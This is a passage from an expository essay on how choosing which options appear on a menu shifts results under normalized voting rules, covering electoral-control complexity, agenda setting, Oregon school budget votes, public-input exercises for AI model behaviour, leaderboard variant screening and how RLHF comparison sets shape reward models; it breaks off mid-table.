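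If groups of candidates can coordinate in this way and people vote sincerely, the Condorcet winner wins in every stable situation. This holds for any rule that elects a candidate whenever a majority ranks her first. The Condorcet winner also wins if groups of voters can coordinate, as long as she runs. But she can lose if voters are strategic only individually. Suppose three candidates each have one supporter, and all three voters vote for the rightmost candidate whenever she runs. No voter can change the result alone, and the candidates can't improve on it either, because the winner won't withdraw. So strategic voters can get a worse result than sincere ones, even when the candidates coordinate just as well.

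### Candidacy under normalized utilities

Nobody appears to have studied these games for rules that normalize utilities. The literature that Lang and colleagues and *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) review mostly concerns ranked ballots, with some work on approval ballots in elections with several winners. Green-Armytage came close, rescaling each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 in simulations of strategic voting, but left range voting out of the simulations of entry and exit, reasoning that it should be minimally susceptible to such moves. Green-Armytage notes that it would not be susceptible at all if voters based their rating scales on all the potential candidates. If voters base their scales only on the candidates who are running, however, the contractor's proposal shows that the effect can be large.

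Some of the results that Lang and colleagues prove also apply to normalized rules. With three potential options, a stable menu exists under any rule that picks a single winner, but that menu may not include the option that would win if all three were on it.

| Friends | Coast | Lake | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of them | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two others | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The fifth | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

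The lake wins from the full menu because four of the five friends like it almost as much as their favorite. But it would lose to either alternative by three votes to two. If the sponsor of the hills prefers the coast to the lake, they can withdraw the hills. That leaves a majority vote between the coast and the lake, which the coast wins. The lake can't win from any stable menu here, because the only other menu it wins from is the one where it stands alone, and then the other sponsors would enter their options.

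Sponsors can also compete by adding options. Suppose Ana and Ben's menu always contains $x$, $y$ and $w$. The sponsor of $z$ prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $w$. Another sponsor has the opposite preferences and can propose $t$, worth 5 to Ben and −30 to Ana. With range normalization over the menu, the winners are as follows.

| | Without $t$ | With $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Without $z$ | $y$ | $w$ |
| With $z$ | $x$ | $y$ |

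Each sponsor does better by entering, whatever the other does. Both therefore enter, and $y$ wins, just as it would have if both had stayed out. The result alone shows no sign of manipulation, but a different option would have won if only one sponsor had entered.

This balance depends on $z$ and $t$ being equally extreme. Suppose the sponsors can also choose how bad to make their proposals. If there is no limit, no pair of proposals is stable. The sponsor of $z$ can always make $x$ win by proposing something worse for Ben, and the sponsor of $t$ can then make $w$ win by proposing something worse for Ana. If there is a limit, proposing the worst option allowed never hurts a sponsor, because reducing an opponent's weight can only move the result in the direction the sponsor wants. If the worst that anyone can propose is −30 for Ben but only −10 for Ana, Ben's range becomes 40 and Ana's 20,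 so Ben loses influence and $x$ wins.

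## How hard is it to find the option that changes the winner?

Each sponsor in the previous section only had to decide whether to propose one option. A person who controls the whole menu and has a list of 40 possible additions can choose from over a trillion selections, and each addition can change several people's weights at once. In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that this difficulty might be useful, because it may not matter much that an election can be rigged in principle if working out how takes too long.

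### Electoral control

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied what they called electoral control, in which a person called the chair changes the winner by changing the structure of the election and not the votes. The chair may add candidates from a fixed list, delete candidates, or hold a preliminary round among some of them. (The chair may also add or remove voters, but that doesn't affect the set of candidates.) Control is constructive if the chair wants a particular candidate to win and destructive if the chair wants one to lose. A destructive chair may not delete the disliked candidate. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) compares adding and deleting candidates to deciding which motions, bills and proposals reach an agenda.

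In the standard model, the chair knows exactly how everyone would vote. A rule is immune to a type of control if the chair can never succeed. It is vulnerable if the chair can sometimes succeed and an algorithm can always determine quickly whether a given election is such a case. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the election's size, such as its square or cube. A rule is resistant if the chair can sometimes succeed but determining whether this is possible in a given election is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions are easy to check once found, and no known algorithm solves all cases of such a problem quickly. The obvious method is to try every combination, but each further option on the list doubles the work. The chair may still succeed under a resistant rule, and some elections may be easy to manipulate.

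### Range voting with and without normalization

*Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (Menton, 2010) compares two versions of range voting in which scores are whole numbers from 0 to some maximum. One adds the scores as given. The other first rescales each voter's scores for the candidates in the race to run from 0 to the maximum, which is range normalization over the menu. Menton justifies the rescaling by noting that a voter who wanted as much influence as possible would use the whole scale anyway.

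| What the chair does | Range voting | Normalized range voting |
|---|---|---|
| Adds candidates to make one win | immune | resistant |
| Adds candidates to make one lose | vulnerable | resistant |
| Deletes candidates to make one win | vulnerable | resistant |
| Deletes candidates to make one lose | immune | resistant |

Without normalization, a candidate's total doesn't depend on who else is running. Adding rivals therefore can't make a losing candidate win, and deleting rivals can't make a winner lose, which explains the two immune entries. The two vulnerable entries are easy for the chair for the same reason. The chair can make the current winner lose by adding any available candidate whose total is at least as high, and can make a loser win by deleting every rival whose total is at least as high as the loser's.

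Normalization removes this separation. In one of Menton's examples, 15 voters give scores from 0 to 2. Seven give 2 points to $a$ and 0 to everyone else, four give 2 to $b$ and 0 to everyone else, and four give 2 to $c$, 1 to $b$ and 0 to $a$.

Candidate $a$ wins with 14 points, against 12 for $b$ and 8 for $c$. If the chair deletes $c$, the last four voters' scores for $b$ double, and $b$ wins 16 to 14. Candidate $a$ would still have won under plain range voting.

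Menton counts the resistant entries in favor of normalized range voting, but they are not all improvements. In the first and last rows, normalization makes an impossible task possible, though sometimes hard to work out. In the other two, it makes an easy task harder, but under plain range voting the chair can succeed only by adding a candidate who can match the winner's score or by removing all the stronger ones. A losing candidate's presence never changes which of two others wins under plain range voting.

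### How the rescaling hides a covering problem

Menton proves that adding candidates is NP-hard by showing that a chair who could always solve it quickly could also quickly solve the hitting set problem, which is known to be NP-hard. An example of the hitting set problem is deciding whether a company can brief at most $k$ employees so that every project team includes somebody who was briefed. This is easy with a few teams, but no known method is fast for every large company.

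Menton builds an election from the company. The chair wants $w$ to beat $c$ and may add one candidate for each of the $n$ employees. There are $m$ teams, and any score not listed is 0. The voters are as follows.

| Number of voters | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| $2m(k+1)+4n$ | $c$ | |
| $3m(k+1)+2k+1$ | $w$ | |
| 4 for each employee | that employee | $w$ |
| $2(k+1)$ for each team | every member of the team | $c$ |

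While an employee is out of the race, the four voters who like that employee best have $w$ as their favorite, so rescaling raises their score for $w$ from 1 to 2. When the employee enters, the score falls back to 1. Each addition therefore costs $w$ four points. In the same way, each team's voters give $c$ two points until a member of the team enters, and one point afterwards. This costs $c$ a total of $2(k+1)$ points per team, however many of its members enter. If the chair adds $j$ employees who together cover $h$ of the $m$ teams, then $c$'s lead over $w$ is

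$$2(k+1)(m-h) + 4(j-k) - 2$$

If every team is covered, the first term is zero and $w$ wins exactly when $j$ is at most $k$. If two or more teams are left out, $c$ stays ahead. A selection that misses one team can make $w$ win only if it uses fewer than $k/2$ employees. Adding somebody from the missing team then covers every team within the limit of $k$. So the chair can make $w$ win if and only if the company can cover its teams with $k$ briefings.

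Three employees, the teams $\{b_1, b_2\}$ and $\{b_2, b_3\}$, and a limit of one briefing give an election with 55 voters, in which $c$ leads $w$ by 56 to 54. If the chair adds $b_2$, who is on both teams, $w$ wins by 50 to 48. Adding $b_1$ alone leaves $c$ ahead by 52 to 50, and adding $b_1$ and $b_3$ leaves $c$ ahead by 48 to 46. Of the eight possible selections, only $b_2$ alone makes $w$ win. No added candidate ever gets more than 24 points.

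The middle score is essential to the proof. If voters could give only 0 or 1, rescaling would never change the result, and normalized range voting would be the same as approval voting, which is immune to constructive control by adding candidates.

A chair who wants to avoid attention might swap candidates one for one, so that the number of candidates stays the same. Erdélyi, Zorn and co-authors settled this case in a 2021 article, which forms part of Zorn's thesis, *Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections* (2025). Range voting is vulnerable to such swaps, whether the chair wants a candidate to win or to lose, and normalized range voting is resistant in both cases. In the proof for the destructive case, the only available replacements are exact clones of the candidate the chair wants to defeat. Adding a clone changes no voter's range, so each swap has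 the same effect as a deletion, and finding the right swaps is at least as hard as finding the right deletions.

### The cost of cloning

Cloning an existing candidate is more predictable than adding a new one because the chair knows roughly where voters will rank the clone. *Cloning in Elections*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, studies how cheaply a campaign manager could make a candidate win by cloning under ranked voting. The manager can't control how voters rank the clones relative to each other, so the paper distinguishes cloning that works for every such order from cloning that works for at least one.

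Under the veto rule, where the candidate with the fewest last places wins, cloning any candidate enough times guarantees that one of the clones wins, because at least one will be nobody's last choice. Under veto, plurality and minimax, it is easy to find the cheapest cloning that works for at least one way voters might order the clones. Under minimax, though, the required order may be very unlikely. Elkind and co-authors simulated five voters who ordered 20 clones at random, and the clones divided the voters as thoroughly as the method can require in only one of a million trials.

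Under the Borda rule, finding which candidates to clone is easy if every clone costs the same but NP-hard if some candidates are more expensive to clone than others. The best candidate to clone may be a third candidate rather than the manager's favorite or its rival. Suppose the manager wants $c$ to win, three voters rank four candidates $a, c, b, d$, and a fourth ranks them $d, c, b, a$. Then $a$ beats $c$ by 9 points to 8. If the manager replaces $b$ with three clones, $c$ wins by 16 to 15, however the voters order the clones. With $k$-approval, where voters give a point to each of their top $k$ candidates, deciding whether cloning could work is NP-hard for any $k$ of at least 2, even if clones are free. Zorn extends the analysis to committee elections and finds that cloning is hard in general and easy only for simple rules and a few special cases.

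These results are about ranked ballots. Under range normalization, exact clones can't change the weights, so there is nothing to search for. Under variance normalization they can, but a chair with only a few distinct options could test different numbers of copies. Four options with one to ten copies of each give only 10,000 menus.

### Does the difficulty protect anyone?

In an earlier thesis, *Range voting is resistant to control* (2009), Menton wrote that strong computational barriers can give "sufficient confidence in the integrity of an election". *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (2024) calls such a barrier a complexity shield. But NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, and Menton acknowledges that the control problems may not be hard on average. *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* (2019) describes NP-hardness alone as an unreliable defense against control.

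Finding additions that change the winner is hard only when both the list of possible additions and the number of changes the chair can make are large. With 20 possible additions, there are about a million selections, and an ordinary computer can add up the scores for all of them. A longer list gives little extra protection against manipulation if the chair can make only a few changes. There are 166,750 ways to add one, two or three options from a list of a hundred.

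Having few voters also helps the chair under range normalization. Each voter's weight depends only on their best and worst options, so in any set of additions that makes $x$ win, at most two per voter affect the weights. The chair can drop the rest, and $x$ still wins. With two voters, the chair never needs to add more than four options, which leaves about four million selections to check from a list of a hundred. But *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) found that the difficulty of control varies much more between rules when there are few voters. Under Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, control by adding candidates is NP-complete even with eight voters, according to *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025).

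*Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) translates control by deletion into integer programs, which general-purpose solvers can work on. In *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026) study votes on which public projects to fund. They prove that control is NP-hard under many of the rules for these votes, though some natural cases have fast algorithms. They also use control by deletion to measure how strong a losing project was.

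The difficulty can also harm the group. The chair needs to find only one selection from a long list of options that changes the winner, while an auditor who wants to show that no selection would have done so has to rule out all of them.

All of this assumes that the chair must choose from a fixed list. A chair who can invent an option has a much easier task, because there is no covering problem to solve. In the 55-voter election, eight voters belong to the two teams' groups and give $c$ only 1 point before rescaling. If a new candidate were the favorite of three of them and everyone else scored that candidate 0, $c$'s total would fall from 56 to 53, and $w$ would win with 54.

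If the chair can also choose how bad the new option is for each person, there is a general recipe. First, find positive weights $v_i$ under which the chair's favorite comes first. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of people and options. Then propose an option $z$ with

$$u_i(z) = \max_S u_i - \frac{t}{v_i}$$

where $S$ is the old menu and $t$ is a number large enough to make $z$ everyone's worst option. Each person's range is now $t/v_i$, so their effective weight is $v_i/t$, exactly in the proportions the chair wanted. The new option gets 0 points from everybody and can't win. For Ana and Ben, weights of 1 and 3 would elect Ben's favorite, $w$. With $t = 30$, the recipe gives an option worth −20 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and $w$ beats the compromise $y$ by 1.67 to 1.60. So a single invented option can elect anything that comes first under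 some set of positive weights.

A partly similar problem arises in ranked voting. *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011) examines which existing candidates could still win after a given number of newcomers enter, if voters might rank the newcomers anywhere. Under $k$-approval, this is easy to determine for one or two newcomers and is NP-complete only when there are at least three newcomers and $k$ is at least 3.

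The chair can't choose people's utilities for a real proposal, so the chair still has to think of one that the right people would hate. The chair also has to know who those people are. The standard model assumes this knowledge, but rough knowledge may be enough. A chair who knows only that Ben would find a proposal terrible and Ana would find it tolerable can make $x$ win without calculating anything.

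## Who decides which options are on the menu?

Formal models of control usually assume that one chair decides the whole menu. In practice, several people share this job, and they can change the menu in different ways.

| Power | Who might hold it | Possible effect when a group normalizes over the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing: putting an option on the menu | a school superintendent, a company writing survey items | lowers the range-normalized weight of people whose range the option extends |
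| Screening: keeping an option off | a committee chair, a platform's moderators | raises the range-normalized weight of people who had it as their sole best or worst |
| Merging: combining several options into one | researchers tidying a list of statements | none under range normalization if the options are clones, but some under variance normalization |
| Splitting: replacing one option with several versions | a developer entering several versions of a model | the same as for merging |
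| Ordering: deciding what the group votes on first | a legislative leader | changes weights at each stage if the group rescales over the options still in play |

Committee chairs often hold several of these powers. Fischbacher and Schudy note that a chair may choose both the voting procedure and which options go to a vote. In the US House of Representatives, the majority party can use the Rules Committee to bring a bill to a vote with no amendments allowed, and its leaders can keep other bills off the floor. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe public agencies that draft ballot measures. Voters may have to choose between overcrowded schools and a particular bond issue that they cannot amend.

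These institutions count votes and do not normalize utilities. They show how much power someone can gain by controlling the menu, but none of that power comes from rescaling utilities.

### Agendas in committees

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to keep in its fleet. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about these. The club was going to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that under some circumstances a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how broad those circumstances were or exactly why the influence worked.

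Voters can weaken an agenda setter by looking ahead and voting strategically, but how much depends on the type of agenda. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, much of the theory held that a setter is close to a dictator when people vote sincerely and far weaker when they vote strategically, but that theory considered only amendment agendas. Congress and other bodies often use other types, which give the setter more influence even over strategic voters.

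A setter who can make one proposal after another may be more powerful still. Suppose three voters each hold 4 of 12 units of money, and a chair with no vote holds none. The chair first proposes giving the voters 5, 5 and 0 and keeping 2, which the first two voters approve because they gain. Next, the chair proposes 6, 0 and 1, which the first and third voters approve. Finally, the chair proposes 0, 1 and 2, which the second and third voters approve. The chair now has 9 of the 12 units, and a majority approved every step.

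These voters look only one step ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that looking further ahead may not help them. In its model, each approved proposal becomes the new status quo, the setter tailors the next proposal to it, and voters anticipate this. The setter still gets her favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when a group divides resources, as in the example, and in many other settings with a rich set of possible policies.

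All of this comes only from the chair's control of the agenda. Each voter has one vote throughout, and the chair wins by choosing which two options voters compare.

### School budgets and bad fallbacks

When the setter can make only one proposal, the outcome depends on what happens if voters reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that a majority will approve. The official makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If it fails, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law.

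Suppose each voter has an ideal budget and dislikes being a given amount above it as much as being the same amount below. A voter then supports a proposal larger than the fallback if her ideal is at least halfway between the two. If $m$ is the median voter's ideal and $r$ is a fallback below it, the largest budget that can pass is

$$E^* = 2m - r$$

If the median voter's ideal budget is \$10 million, a fallback of \$8 million lets the official pass \$12 million, and a fallback of zero lets the official pass \$20 million. If anyone could put a rival budget on the ballot, \$10 million would beat both. If the fallback is at or above the median voter's ideal, the official can't pass a budget larger than the fallback.

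The symmetry is only for convenience. Romer and Rosenthal prove that as long as each voter likes budgets less as they move away from her ideal in either direction, lowering a fallback that is below the median ideal never reduces the approved budget. In the 1970s, Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, which would make agencies justify their spending from scratch. Based on their result, Romer and Rosenthal warned that if committees became lax about these reviews, the threat of a zero budget could help agencies whose programs most people wanted to keep.

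Oregon's school budget votes offered a good test. Each district could spend a fallback amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending increased by 6% a year. By 1971, the 1916 figure had grown about 25-fold, but many districts still had a fallback of zero or close to it. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a fallback below about \$211 per student was too low to keep schools open. Districts just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income, tax costs and family size. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

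The threat was real, since some districts' schools had closed for months after voters rejected a budget. Voters also behaved almost as if they were unaware of state aid, which averaged \$229 per student, so the fallback looked worse to them than it was. A superintendent could therefore gain from voters' apparent ignorance of the aid as well as from the law.

Superintendents did not fully control the outcome, since voters rejected the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts. After the defeat, 16 of these districts put the same budget to a second vote, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest an explanation other than a failure to learn. A first defeat may bring out more parents, who now fear that the schools will close, so the same budget has a better chance the second time.

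A later change in the law provides better evidence than comparing districts in a single year, because districts with low fallbacks may have differed in other ways. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed every district at least its previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

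The model assumes the official knows what voters want and asks for as much as they will accept. Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what they are voting on. Under some conditions, any such uncertainty leaves them choosing between the status quo and the setter's favorite policy, neither of which has to be close to what any voter wants.

### Why a threat is different from rescaling

A bad fallback and the option $z$, which was worth −30 to Ben, can both help the person who controls the menu, but in different ways. Voters approve the \$20 million budget because they would get nothing if they refused. Nobody expected $z$ to happen, and adding it gave neither Ana nor Ben any more reason to prefer $x$. It made $x$ win by reducing the weight of Ben's preference between $x$ and $y$.

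The superintendent also has to keep the \$10 million budget off the ballot, whereas $z$ changed the result with the compromise still on the menu. A fallback helps the superintendent most when it is terrible for most people, but an option that is equally terrible for everyone doesn't change how range normalization ranks the others.

The same bad option can even shift the results of the two procedures in opposite directions. Suppose 60 parents and 40 other taxpayers value three outcomes as follows.

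| Outcome | Each parent | Each other taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Large school budget | 100 | 0 |
| Small school budget | 90 | 10 |
| Closed schools | 0 | 8 |

If the menu contains only the two budgets, range normalization is a majority vote, and the large budget wins by 60 to 40. Adding closed schools to the menu stretches the parents' range from 10 to 100 and leaves the other taxpayers' range at 10. The small budget now wins with 94 points, against 60 for the large one and 32 for closing the schools. Parents lose influence over the size of the budget because they have the most to lose from closure. In Oregon's referendums, a similar threat helped officials get larger budgets.

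The Oregon ballots could not have shown this effect, because they had only two options.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI developers have begun to ask members of the public how their models should behave, and the organizers of these exercises have a great deal of control over which options are on the menu. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 Americans for principles and used the result to train a chatbot at the AI company Anthropic. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts statements for small groups to agree on. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, whose views OpenAI compared with its Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should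 behave.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Habermas Machine | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the options? | participants, after examples from the researchers | a language model | language models |
| Who narrowed them down? | the researchers | a model predicting each person's ranking | OpenAI |
| What did participants give? | agree, disagree or pass | rankings and ratings | rankings and reasons |
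| What decided the result? | agreement across opinion groups | a ranked voting rule | comparison with the Model Spec, then internal review |

None of these procedures normalized utilities, so they too are examples of agenda power only.

Participants had the most control over proposals in Collective Constitutional AI, where they submitted 1,127 statements for one another to vote on. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 "seed" statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used in training. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them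 if there were fewer, before adding their own, so the seeds could have influenced the first contributions and, through them, later ones. Testing this would require a second group with different seeds.

In the Habermas Machine, each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model used the group's opinions to write candidate statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule that is independent of clones combined the predictions. Participants then ranked the statements they received, and the same rule picked the winner. But the rule can't select a view that the first model never wrote down, and the system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse beyond excluding exact duplicates. Participants could criticize the winning statement, and the model then wrote new versions. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised winner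 to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Participants had less say over the questions, which a language model drafted from a few examples and the researchers vetted, leaving about 5,500.

OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey, favoring cases where people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI generated three to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

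Participants could write their own criteria for a good response. In a follow-up that reused the prompts, OpenAI showed people six criteria and asked them to rate each from −10 to 10. They could also add criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these, so a new idea could not attract wider support as it could in Collective Constitutional AI. The ends of the scale are the same whichever criteria people see, so the raw ratings could be added without rescaling. If each participant's ratings were first rescaled to have the same spread, the six supplied criteria would help determine how much each person counted.

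### Screening and merging the public's ideas

Huang and colleagues reduced 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it. Some of these decisions required judgment. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so.

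They then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". An algorithm divided participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. If $p_g(s)$ is the estimated share of group $g$ that agrees with statement $s$, the statement's score is

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_g p_g(s)$$

Each statement's score is its support in one group multiplied by its support in the other, so a statement with 70% support in both groups (0.49) ranks above one with 90% in one group and 50% in the other (0.45). Huang and colleagues kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. The developer's document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included, though not which ones. They say there was no "true" threshold and that they wanted two constitutions of comparable length.

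Three people also merged similar statements by hand. Each statement had its own score, so a duplicate could not have taken votes from the original. But leaving both in the constitution would have given the idea extra weight in training, which Huang and colleagues wanted to prevent. Merging limited the influence of people who happened to submit the same idea many times.

The consensus score uses no utilities, but it can produce an effect similar to rescaling. Suppose the algorithm finds groups of 700 and 300 people. One person's change of mind moves the agreement rate by 1/700 in the larger group and by 1/300 in the smaller. If both groups support a statement at the same rate, someone in the smaller group has about 2.3 times as much influence on its score. The groups depend on how people voted on all the statements, so adding or removing statements could move people between groups and change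 how much their votes on the other statements count. Nothing suggests that the researchers used the list in this way. They were trying to avoid biasing the result, so any such effect would have been accidental.

OpenAI did most of its merging after the vote. A researcher or a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations and turned them into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, which it lists as a limitation.

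The organizers published many of these decisions. Huang and colleagues released the anonymized votes and their code, and listed the seed statements and the statements they merged. Anyone can use these to recalculate the scores with some statements left out. OpenAI released its dataset of public input, so others can check how participants ranked the responses. But they can't use it to learn how participants would have ranked responses to other prompts, or to reconstruct the company's internal discussions.

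### Leaderboards for AI models

On some leaderboards, the options are AI models. Chatbot Arena users compare two anonymous responses to the same prompt and vote on which is better, and the site turns these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

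This raises scores even if the variants are equally good, because each measured rating contains random error. The highest of 27 independent ratings with normally distributed errors will on average be about two standard errors too high. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real, but the published rating still tends to be too high. The developer benefits by screening out its own weaker results, without changing the weight of users' votes.

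Redundant entries can also change the order of the other models. Suppose models A and B each win half their contests against each other. A beats C 80% of the time and D 60%, while B beats C 60% and D 75%. If every pair meets equally often, the widely used Bradley-Terry method ranks models by their average win rate, so A leads B by 63.3% to 61.7%. If D's developer enters an identical copy of D, B leads A by 65% to 62.5%, because the average now counts B's best matchup twice.

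*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025) proposes ratings that avoid this problem. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses prompts and two others choose models, and derives the ratings from an equilibrium of the game. Redundant models or prompts then don't affect the ratings, which is a form of clone independence. But clones distort leaderboards through an average over opponents, without rescaling any user's preferences, so leaderboards are another case of agenda power only.

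### Has anyone used the rescaling effect on purpose?

There appears to be no documented case of anyone adding or removing options to change people's weights under a normalized rule. People do use menus deliberately in settings where there are no normalized scales to manipulate. Oregon's superintendents behaved much as the budget-maximizing model predicts, and a developer that publishes only its best score knows it is leaving out the others.

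The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that normalized rules are safe, because few of the institutions that researchers have studied closely use such rules, and manipulation would be hard to recognize in those that do. Someone who proposed $z$ to weaken Ben would look the same as someone who sincerely thought $z$ was a good idea. The effect on Ben would be the same too, because the weights depend on which options are on the menu, not on why they were put there.

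If the group published everyone's original utilities, an outsider could check whether any losing option had changed the winner, as $z$ did, by removing each one in turn and recalculating the totals. The outsider could do this without knowing anyone's motive. To detect screening, the outsider would also need to know which proposals the chair had rejected and how people valued them. Groups rarely collect this information, since proposals are usually rejected early to save everyone the trouble of considering them.

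## How do the responses shown to annotators shape what an AI learns from them?

AI developers also present people with options during training. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called annotators compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. Annotators rarely write the responses. The developer chooses the prompts and the model that generates the responses, so it largely determines the comparison set, which is the set of responses that annotators judge against one another.

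### From comparisons to scores

In standard RLHF, a language model randomly samples two responses to a prompt, such as "Describe Paris", and an annotator picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer fits a reward function to these choices, which gives each response a score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry method, which many leaderboards also use. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring response $y$ to response $z$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

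$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(y)-\text{score}(z))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% probability. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

Each response has a single score for all annotators. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer $y$ to $z$ and 40% firmly prefer $z$, the fit scores $y$ about 0.4 higher than $z$. It would do the same if every annotator were torn and chose $y$ six times out of ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

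### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators really disagree, the fitted model ranks responses by their average win rate. A response's average win rate is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random member of the comparison set. This ranking method is essentially the Borda rule from ranked voting.

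The proof is short. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the compared responses come. At the best fit, every response $y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(y)-\text{score}(z))}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[P(y \succ z)\bigr]$$

where $P(y \succ z)$ is now the actual share of annotators who prefer $y$. The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and the right side is the real one. If the prediction were too low, raising the score of $y$ would improve the fit. Every response faces the same opponents, and the left side increases with the score of $y$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before anyone applied it to chatbots. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can score each response separately.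 Real reward functions have to generalize from a small number of comparisons, so they follow the rule only approximately.

The distribution $D$ determines the menu of options against which each response is compared, so a response's score depends on which other responses were sampled and how often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, in the average, the fit in effect replaces each annotator's utility for a response with the response's percentile, the share of the comparison set that the annotator likes less (counting ties as half). Like range normalization, this puts every annotator on a scale between 0 and 1. But the gap between two responses on this scale depends on how many other responses the annotator ranks between them, not on how much the annotator prefers one to the other.

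The AI can therefore fail to learn how strongly people hold their preferences. In an example from the same paper, a company asks high school students whether they want its college admissions chatbot to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. Most of its customers have high incomes and mildly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the students who need them.

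A better fit could not solve this problem in general, because comparisons alone don't contain enough information. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct two populations that produce the same data, with $a$ winning a third of the comparisons. In the first, everyone leans toward $b$ and chooses $a$ a third of the time. In the second, half the people overwhelmingly prefer $b$, and the other half lean toward $a$ and choose it about two thirds of the time. The average preference for $b$ can be far stronger in the second population.

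### Copying a response that loses

Suppose that 100 annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, $r$ about romance, $a$ about art and $f$ about food. In direct comparisons, $r$ beats $a$ 60% of the time and $f$ 55% of the time, and $a$ beats $f$ 70% of the time. If we count each response as winning half the time against itself, the average win rates are

$$r: \frac{0.5+0.6+0.55}{3} = 0.55 \qquad a: \frac{0.4+0.5+0.7}{3} \approx 0.533$$

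and $f$ comes last with 0.417. Now add an exact copy of $f$ to the comparison set:

$$r: \frac{0.5+0.6+0.55+0.55}{4} = 0.55 \qquad a: \frac{0.4+0.5+0.7+0.7}{4} = 0.575$$

The description of art now has the highest score, although a majority still prefers romance to each of the others. Copying $f$ helps $a$ because $a$ beats $f$ by more than $r$ does.

The following rankings would produce these percentages. The last two columns show how many places above $a$ each annotator ranks $r$. The number is negative if the annotator prefers $a$.

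| Annotators | Ranking, best first | $r$ above $a$ before copying | $r$ above $a$ after copying $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
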